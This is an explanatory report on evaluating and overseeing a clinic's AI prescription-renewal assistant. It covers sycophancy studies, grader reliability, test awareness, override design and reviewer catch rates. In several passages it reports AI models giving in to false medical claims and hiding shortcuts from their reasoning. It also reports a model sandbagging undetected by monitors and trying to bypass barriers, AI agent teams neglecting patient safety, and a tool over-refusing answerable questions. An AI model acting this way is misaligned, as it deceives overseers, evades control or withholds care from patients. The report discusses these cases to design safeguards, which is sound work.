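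Advice from 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The researchers calculated that if the doctor did nothing, there would be a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

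In one case, an omission combined with deference to the patient. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended giving the next dose more slowly and with extra medication.

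These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, not how often patients were injured. Wu and colleagues also say that their automated marker was strict about actions a reply implied but did not state. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences among them, but vendors still advertise their rank. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, promotes Doximity's result, and AMBOSS also says it ranked first. A buyer should ask which measure each company used and how large the difference was.

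The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, found a similar problem with omissions through its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on regulatory problems, using their real products. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines. Reviewers checked its answers to all 333 test questions and found no major hallucinations, meaning false content that could have affected a clinical decision. The general-purpose model GPT-4o produced 6 major hallucinations in 80 tests.

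By the rule of three, 333 tests without a major hallucination are compatible with a major hallucination rate of up to 0.9%. In 35 tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline also responded that it lacked the information to answer, although the information was available. GPT-4o never did this. The developer later worked to reduce these omissions, which the report attributes to very strict safeguards against hallucination. A buyer who had asked only about major hallucinations would have seen none and missed the omissions. For the same reason, the clinic group tests its assistant for wrong refusals as well as unsafe renewals.

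Participants in the regulator's workshop suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and using it to detect changes afterwards. This is not official policy, and it would need a shared definition first. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) found no consensus on what counts as a hallucination. Only 5 of the 21 sources it reviewed were empirical studies.

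### Models that give in

In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Shan Chen and colleagues gave five models illogical requests. A typical request was to tell people that a brand-name drug was unsafe and that they should take the generic version instead, although the two are the same drug. Some models complied every time. They complied less often when the instructions allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first.

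*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes this kind of failure as compliance by models that know enough to refuse, and notes that most such studies use a single request. The models in the 2025 study are several generations old, but the problem still appears in newer research. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which many models yielded the first few times a user pushed back in a medical conversation.

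The way researchers count failures affects what they find. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports 1.2 million trials that used two methods. In some trials, the user's false claim came with the question, and the model counted as giving in if its wrong answer matched the claim. A model that didn't know the answer could therefore appear to be giving in. In the other trials, the model answered first and counted as giving in only if it then abandoned a correct answer.

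*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a related problem with tests in which a simulated patient reveals the case gradually. If the model changes its answer, researchers can't tell whether it is reacting to the patient's belief, to new clinical information or to disagreement in general. The clinic group's neutral and pressing versions of each request avoid both problems, as long as the two versions use the same record.

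The test cases should also vary when the pressure arrives. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* describes an experiment in which made-up sources made models more likely to give in when included with the question, but less likely when presented after the model had answered. For the renewal assistant, some cases should have the patient attach a forged letter from another doctor to the first message, and others should have the patient produce it only after a refusal.

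### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A test that marks each answer separately can miss harm even if every mark is correct. Suppose a patient asks for each month's supply of sleeping tablets five days early, always with a plausible reason. Each renewal looks harmless on its own, but after six months the patient has an extra month's supply. The clinic group would find this only by testing a series of requests from the same patient.

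Conversation also makes basic clinical work harder. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 333 tasks that required them to question a virtual patient and use clinical tools. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on fewer than 30% of tasks, although their diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%. Some models diagnosed well from a complete chart but much worse when they had to get the information by talking to the patient.

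*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harm that accumulates. In its framework, SIM-VAIL, one language model played a vulnerable user, another was the chatbot under test, and a third scored the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or help with something risky. They tested nine chatbots three times with each user, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

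The main measure was concerning behaviour, scored from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Mentally healthy users who wanted the same things got significantly less concerning replies. The danger was greatest when ordinary supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem, as warm agreement might strengthen a delusion.

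The chatbots' average scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except in the Grok family. In some conversations the chatbot behaved badly and then recovered, so a marker who read only the last reply would have missed the bad behaviour. OpenAI now uses mental health tests in which a simulated user responds to the model, and the tests check every reply instead of just the last.

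Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered version. The effect was modest, but it suggests that intervening early helps somewhat.

The study can't establish how often real users come to harm. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and the chatbots were models from 2024 and 2025, without the filters and memory that a finished product might have. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which funded the part involving human raters and makes a competing chatbot that the study didn't test. Ten exchanges also fit into a single evening, too short a time to reveal the slow-growing dependence that worries Williams and colleagues.

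### Who marks the answers

Large tests use models as markers because few organisations can pay clinicians to read tens of thousands of replies. Models can mark well when the task is narrow. In NOHARM, the marker matched each reply to a list of actions that physicians had already rated. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

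Models seem much less reliable when they give an overall score. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which different models' absolute scores barely agreed (about 0.04), although each model was consistent with itself. The clinic group should therefore have a model answer specific questions, such as whether the draft renews the drug and whether it mentions the kidney result. Ordinary software can answer the first question by reading the order.

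In SIM-VAIL, two models from different companies scored whole conversations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the model's and 0.41 with each other's. A model can therefore match a typical clinician, but on a question where clinicians often disagree. This makes it reasonable to use the model to compare chatbots, but gives little reason to trust its rating of any one reply.

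Markers may also favour models like themselves. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude models both to play the user and to score the replies, so they repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. This was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test, but the change shows how much a score can depend on which models play the user and mark the replies.

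A marker that misses failures also raises the upper bound given by the rule of three. In the earlier example, the developer's judge failed only 8 of the 20 replies that clinicians would have failed, or 40%. If that judge found no failures in 300 replies, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ (300 × 0.4), or 2.5%, instead of 1%, and the test would no longer show that the assistant meets the limit. The sample that clinicians mark must therefore include replies that the judge passed.

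### Questions the model has seen, and tests it recognises

A model may do well on a public test because the questions and answers were in its training data. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by publishing 30% of their cases and keeping the rest private. They also built two systems with access to the published answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed that pattern, so memorised answers probably don't explain its results.

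The clinic group can keep its own test cases private, but it has to send them to the assistant to run the test, and the company behind the model may store them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions from that model because Anthropic required users to let the company keep prompts for 30 days. The group's contract should prohibit training on the test cases, and the group should replace some of them each year even with that clause.

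A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, such as remarks about how someone will grade the answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot detected the audit, but this is only partly reassuring because a model can detect a test without writing that down.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

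OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told the new model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that a renewal assistant would do so without instructions, but the clinic group shouldn't accept reasoning that looks harmless as evidence that a draft is safe. It should also make its tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. It can adapt real requests, send them through the usual system and compare the failure rate with the rate clinicians find in a sample of real drafts. If the assistant fails 0.5% of test cases and 3% of comparable real ones, the group should trust the 3% figure.

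### Testing the version that patients get

Even an honest test may involve a different product from the one patients use. When Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products manually through the interface clinicians use, the products scored lower than they had through a direct software connection, though slight differences in the timing of the tests may explain part of the gap. OpenAI publishes a model's best score across all reasoning-effort settings, but a developer may choose a cheaper setting.

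A product's name doesn't identify the version either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while the company's coding tools kept using the July version under the same name. With Claude Fable 5, filters sent some questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry to a weaker model. If a question about a drug were rerouted in a similar way, the clinic group could test one model while patients relied on another.

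The group should therefore record the exact version, settings and instructions with every result, and ask the developer whether a different model ever answers instead. After an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases. This reveals a change more efficiently than two separate tests. Suppose the new version fails nine cases that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The group should then keep the old version running while the developer investigates, even if the new one scores higher on HealthBench.

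## Designing the override

Even an assistant that passes every test will draft some wrong renewals, so somebody must be able to stop them. The clinic group has to decide who can do that, how quickly, and what happens to the patient in the meantime. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists the powers that overseers need but leaves most of these details open.

### Seven forms of override

An override can act on one prescription or on the whole service. For the renewal assistant, the main forms might work as follows.

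| Form | Who holds it | What it stops | How fast | What the group logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Reviewer | Every order, until the reviewer approves it | Before the order takes effect | Reviewer, decision, time spent, information on screen |
| Editing | Reviewer | The faulty part of a draft | Before the order takes effect | Both versions and the reason for the change |
| Veto | Reviewer or pharmacist | An order that would otherwise go ahead | Within a fixed window, such as four hours | Who opened the draft, and any objection |
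| Reversal afterwards | Prescriber or duty pharmacist | Further doses from an order already sent | Hours to weeks later | When staff found the error, doses taken, who told the patient |
| Handover started by the model | The software triggers it and a clinician takes the case | A case that meets a set condition | At once, but the patient waits for the clinician | The trigger, and the time until a person accepted the case |
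| Review requested by the patient | Patient | A decision about that patient | Before the decision takes effect, if the system holds it | The request, the wait and the outcome |
| Suspension | Named staff on duty | All drafts, or those for one drug | Within minutes | Who stopped it and why, open cases, who restarted it |

Approval and veto differ in what happens when nobody acts. If a reviewer goes home ill, an order that needs approval stays on hold, but an order that is only open to veto goes to the pharmacy. A veto takes less staff time because people act only on the cases they object to. However, a month without objections could mean either that every draft was sound or that nobody reviewed the drafts.

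Pharmacists can also refuse an order. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, every AI-generated renewal must carry a label telling the pharmacist that it came from an automated system, according to Drug Topics (2026). The label gives the pharmacist a reason to check the order more carefully, but it helps little if they can't see the patient's blood tests.

Reversal is the weakest form of override for a single prescription, because the patient may already have taken the drug. Another Utah pilot, with the company Legion, comes to rely on it in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the physician's agreement with the system must exceed 98%. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. That allows up to nine disagreements, and in each one the patient may already have the tablets.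 After that, only a random monthly sample is reviewed, so most wrong renewals would go unchecked.

Legion's system must also hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Letting patients ask is valuable because it can work even when the model is wrong about everything else. A button on the screen is the most reliable way to do this, since a model might misread a typed request.

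Hospitals call suspension the "kill switch". *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design the switch before a tool launches. This is sensible because a hospital that waits may already have reassigned the staff who used to do the work.

The people who see a problem may lack the authority to stop the system. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) could only recommend suspending the Doctronic pilot, because the state's AI office holds the power to modify or cancel it, as News From The States reports. A hospital would have the same problem if a nurse who noticed wrong doses had to persuade a committee that meets once a month.

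### Mandatory review or review on request

Brown and Yamoah want every autonomous diagnostic system to let a patient or clinician request review by a human professional before anyone acts on an output. They want buyers to judge the system's design, its workflow and the contract by whether a patient or clinician can stop an unreviewed output from taking clinical effect. If neither can, they consider the deployment irresponsible, however well the system performs.

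A buyer can test this before signing. For the renewal assistant, the clinic group could create a fictional patient, ask for a review of that patient's renewal, and check whether the order still reaches a test pharmacy.

Brown and Yamoah are inconsistent about how much review they want. When they introduce the principle, they reason that if a system's outputs have no mandatory human review, one should be required. When they set out the principle in detail, review happens only if somebody asks for it. They define an autonomous diagnostic agent partly by its lack of a mandatory review step, so requiring review of every output would in effect ban such agents, while review on request would let them operate.

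Suppose the clinic group let the assistant renew prescriptions on its own unless a patient asked for a review, and 2% of patients did. The two readings would then compare as follows.

| | Mandatory review | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | 10,000 | 200 |
| Reviewer hours at two minutes each | 333 | About 7 |
| What patients need | Nothing extra | To know that software made the decision, an easy way to object, and time to do so |
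| What the group needs | Enough reviewers for every draft | Somebody to answer requests, and a hold on the order while the patient decides |
| Significant errors reaching patients | 40 | About 99 |

The last row assumes that patients with a wrong draft are no more likely to ask than anyone else, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. Even if those patients were ten times as likely to ask, reviewers would see only 20 of the 100 errors and catch 12.

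Patients are also unlikely to notice the most dangerous errors. Somebody with failing kidneys who asks for their usual dose and gets it sees no reason to complain. Patients are much more likely to object to a refusal, so review on request mainly protects them from wrong refusals.

Brown and Yamoah probably mean review on request, since they write about places that may not have a clinician to review every output. Review on request is a reasonable minimum for any system, because a patient may know something that is missing from the record. Mandatory review is justified for actions that are hard to undo. A buyer should therefore ask whether the system holds every output until a person reviews it and, if not, who can have an output held and for how long.

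### The override requirement for the renewal assistant

With all renewals at A2, the clinic group's override requirement might read as follows.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authority | Any reviewer can reject, change or refer a draft without a manager's consent. The duty pharmacist can suspend the assistant, for one drug or entirely. Only the medical director can restart it. |
| Information shown | The patient's request in their own words, the current dose, other drugs, relevant test results with dates, any scanned letters, and the day the supply runs out |
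| Time allowed | Enough staff for three minutes per draft, and a decision within one working day |
| Enforcement outside the model | The prescribing system accepts an order only from a reviewer's login, which the assistant cannot use |
| Default when nobody responds | The order stays on hold, and the duty pharmacist gets the case at the end of the working day |
| Safe state | The assistant stops drafting, existing drafts stay on hold, and staff handle requests by hand, starting with the patients who will run out first |

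An inspector can test most of these in a day, for example by leaving a draft untouched or trying to send an order from the assistant's login. HITRUST, which certifies security controls, has a less detailed requirement. People must be able to evaluate an AI application's outputs before relying on them, and to intervene in actions such as sending emails or modifying records. HITRUST assessors look for a policy, a procedure, evidence that the controls are in place, and measurements. The requirement sets no minimum review time, so an application that gives reviewers 20 seconds per draft could still meet it.

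Stopping the assistant is deliberately easier than restarting it. An unnecessary suspension takes up staff time and may delay some renewals, but a hasty restart could expose patients to the same fault again.

The information on screen limits what a reviewer can catch. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing electronic record from an in-person provider. The same question applies to the system's reviewers. If a reviewer sees only the information the assistant had, both will miss a blood test that was left out.

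Enforcement has to be outside the model because the model might not follow its instructions. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a Google system that interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice. They judged that instructing the system not to give advice was not enough, since a worried patient might press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful might give one, so they added a second model to screen each reply. Withholding a login from the assistant is a stronger control because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

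The group should also make sure the assistant can't use a session that a reviewer has left open, since a model may try to bypass a barrier, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A shutdown protects patients from wrong renewals but delays correct ones. Suppose the duty pharmacist suspends the assistant on a Monday morning. The group receives about 476 requests each working day, and without its drafts staff need about six minutes for each. Three reviewers working eight hours can handle 240, so the other 236 have to wait.

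If 5% of the day's patients are about to run out of tablets, that is about 24 people. Some may take epilepsy drugs, and a missed dose could cause a seizure. If staff work through the requests in order of arrival, about 12 of the 24 will still be waiting on Tuesday, but staff can deal with all 24 on Monday if they start with the patients who will run out first. Staff must therefore be able to read the list of run-out dates when the assistant is off.

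Suspension also doesn't stop orders that have already gone out. The group needs a list of recent renewals from the faulty version so that staff can check them, cancel those that pharmacies haven't dispensed and contact patients about the rest.

Stopping a conversation can also be dangerous. Suppose a user tells a therapy chatbot that they plan to kill themselves, and a filter closes the chat and displays a phone number. The user has been cut off just after revealing something very hard to say. A safer design would stop the model from writing freely but keep the chat open until a person took over. Until then, messages that clinicians wrote in advance would tell the user that a person was joining and give the number of a crisis line. With Therabot, a mental health chatbot that Vedadi and colleagues mention, a clinician can take over within minutes, so the prepared messages would have to cover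 that wait.

Researchers at Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built a safer kind of stop into a clinic trial of AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients about their symptoms. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched by screen-sharing. The physician had to interrupt for any of four reasons:

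- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or somebody else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physician was on a video call with the patient throughout, out of sight during the chat, and could take over at once. Afterwards, the physician corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. No conversation met the criteria for a stop, so nobody used the stop on a real patient. By the rule of three, a stop could still be needed in up to 3% of conversations. The trial also excluded people with mental health complaints, for whom an interruption might be hardest to handle.

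### How much review the staff can do

At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 10,000 drafts takes about 83 hours a month, or half of one full-time job. At three minutes each, it takes 500 hours, or three full-time jobs. Thirty seconds may be enough to read a draft, but it leaves little time to check it against the patient's record.

Monthly totals also don't show the effect of a missed day. Three reviewers working eight hours can spend three minutes on each of 480 drafts, and about 476 arrive each day. If all three miss one day, they return to a backlog of 476 drafts and can clear only four of them a day, which would take more than five months. In practice they would probably speed up. To finish both days' drafts in one day, they would have about 90 seconds for each, half the required time. A fourth reviewer would let the group clear the backlog in about three days while still spending three minutes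 on each draft.

Larger services need far more people to review AI interactions. ANNA, an AI assistant at the US health system WellSpan, handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. A person reviews every interaction before the system gains more autonomy, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Even at one minute per call, this review would take about 2,300 hours a month, or 14 full-time jobs.

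Watching conversations live, as physicians did in the AMIE trial, takes at least as long as the conversations. This makes sense for a first trial but can't save doctors much time, so developers have proposed several faster methods of oversight.

### Physicians who review later

Vedadi and colleagues separated the patient interview from the physician's review. Their version of AMIE, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, asks about the patient's symptoms and history but leaves diagnosis and treatment advice to a physician. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nothing that g-AMIE proposes reaches the patient until a physician approves it, but the physician can do the review whenever they have time.

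The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the combined result favourably in 68.3% of scenarios with g-AMIE, compared with 35.0% for the doctors and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Those two groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably underestimates them.

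Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. That is a useful saving, but review still takes about 60% as long as a consultation. The physicians also found the reviews demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent raters thought the message to the patient was not edited appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The physicians did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and some of the disagreement may reflect differences in clinical opinion. But the study does not support the assumption that a doctor's edits make a draft safer.

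This is a reason for the clinic group to keep both versions of every edited draft. The physicians also wanted to contact patients directly, which the study's screen didn't allow. A reviewer who suspects a kidney result is out of date should be able to phone the patient or order a new test, instead of having to either approve or refuse.

Some services have physicians review much sooner. With Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. This limits how long a bad reply can go unnoticed, but a doctor has to be available whenever patients are chatting.

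### Escalation started by the software

Another way to save time is to send reviewers only the cases that seem risky. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, built such a process for medication instructions written for patients with cognitive disabilities or poor eyesight. Automatic checks hold an instruction for human review if it is too hard to read, contradicts the recorded dose, timing or route, or omits a safety warning. The log records which check triggered the review, which text it concerned and who must resolve it. They have not yet tested the process with users.

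The weakness is that reviewers never see an error that the checks miss. The catch rate for the whole service becomes:

**overall catch rate = share of errors escalated × catch rate among escalated cases**

Suppose the clinic group's checks escalate 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts, and these contain 70 of the 100 significant errors. In the 333 hours it took to review every draft for two minutes, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each escalated draft. If the extra time raises their catch rate from 60% to 80%, they catch 56 errors and the other 44 reach patients, slightly more than the 40 under full review. Even perfect reviewers would miss 30 errors, because those are in drafts that were not escalated.

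The other 8,000 drafts would also take effect without anyone's approval, so the group would be running most of its service at A3 and would need the alignment evidence for that level.

The override depends on what triggers escalation. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes that a model should assess its own uncertainty, the clinical context and possible ethical problems, and escalate when it finds a problem. The proposal is still a concept and has not been tested clinically. Its main risk is that a model won't escalate a mistake made with high confidence. For example, an assistant that misreads a scanned letter may assign high confidence to the wrong dose. Jerry and colleagues' comparison with recorded data doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it can't detect an error in the record itself.

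The group could combine these triggers with a rule that every draft involving a blood thinner goes to a reviewer, however confident the assistant is. It should also have clinicians check a random sample of the drafts that weren't escalated, since otherwise it would have no way of knowing about the 30 errors in those drafts.

### AI supervisors

Some researchers want other AI models to do much of the checking. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in up to three tiers. Each agent rates a case's risk, states its confidence and reasoning, and recommends whether to escalate. If one agent or the tier as a whole recommends escalation, the case can go to the next tier. A final agent combines the opinions into a decision, and some cases go to a human clinician.

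This system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. Removing the first tier lowered performance the most, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. A hospital might therefore do better to use its best model for the first check than to start with its cheapest and save the best for hard cases.

The agents often asked for a human when they were confident but judged the risk to be high, which is another reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. In a separate study, clinicians' feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%, which still left two in five decisions wrong.

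The design also has a weakness as an override, because a higher tier can reject an escalation and send the case back down. One AI agent could block another's attempt to get more scrutiny. Kim and colleagues tested a related danger by telling some agents to play down risks and resist escalating. Safety fell as they added more of these agents, but less than in two rival systems.

AI agents can neglect safety even without bad instructions. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents build software that decides whether to treat intensive care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how many sepsis cases to miss. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager and eight coders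 running on the same model divided it.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice that it would harm patients, and fix the problem when they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

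Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most effective approach was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product, with the power to change any part of it.

These agents were writing software and all ran on Claude models, so the numbers don't apply to a team that checks prescriptions. The gap also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender instead, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. But the same thing could happen at the clinic group. One agent might check the kidney result, another the drug interactions and a third the message to the patient, while none checked that the message matched the order.

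If the group uses AI supervisors, it should test all the agents together on the group's own cases and make one agent responsible for the complete renewal. That agent could be allowed to hold a draft or send it to a reviewer sooner, but it should not be able to release an order or refuse a request for human review, because a human override requires a person who can overrule every model in the chain.

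## Testing whether people catch the errors

The clinic group's reviewers can reject any draft, but this protects patients only if reviewers notice when a draft is wrong and act. The 60% catch rate in the running example is an assumption. The group has to find out how its own reviewers perform before relying on that figure, because experiments with other clinicians have produced very different results.

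Human review of software output has failed in two opposite ways: people have dismissed the output too readily, and they have accepted it too readily. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Both cases involved older software, so they don't predict how well people review fluent text from a language model.

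### The case against relying on the reviewer

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), published in the BMJ, uses an example to show why a doctor might not override an AI tool's mistake. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right. Even a doctor who has the authority to override and is correct about the lump can therefore find it easier to accept the AI's output.

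Toro-Tobon's wider objection is that clinician review, which the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend, assumes that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can reliably find errors in systems they cannot inspect. If they can't, review mainly moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Toro-Tobon argues this without measuring it, but researchers can test the assumption.

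Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". People have little reason to investigate an agent that is usually right, so they approve one request after another and gradually stop paying close attention. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills decline. When the agent eventually makes a serious mistake, they are poorly prepared to spot it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

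Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop through training. If the clinic group's developer trained the assistant on reviewers' decisions, each wrong renewal that a tired reviewer approved would teach the assistant to treat such renewals as acceptable.

Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as programmers supervising coding agents and people writing essays with chatbots. It also covers both inattention and lack of expertise, which need separate tests because an expert who isn't paying attention can overlook an error, and an attentive beginner may not recognise one.

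### What happens when the advice is wrong

The experiment closest to the clinic group's situation is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed each error before sending the reply.

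On average, the doctors caught about 33% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each draft, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. If the clinic group's reviewers did no better, 67 of its 100 monthly errors would reach patients instead of 40. The study used only four errors and one hospital system, so the group shouldn't adopt 33% as its own catch rate, but it has no good reason to assume 60% either.

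Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for half the physicians on three of the cases. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

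Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors harmed performance only on the three cases that contained them, the effect on those cases was about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

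The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But the trial is a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, is enough protection.

Mistakes that a language model makes on its own can also mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians used CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

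In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The study didn't control which answers seemed well supported, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support. Still, the large gap suggests that a convincing source can make a wrong answer much harder to resist.

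The 65% isn't directly comparable with the catch rate in the patient-message study, because Chanda and colleagues counted only decisions where the physician already had the right answer. A reviewer of a drafted message has to find the mistake without having written a reply first.

### Whether the skill fades

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

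Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why this doesn't prove the AI caused the fall. The patients differed before and after, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed.

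*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away, and measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
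|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

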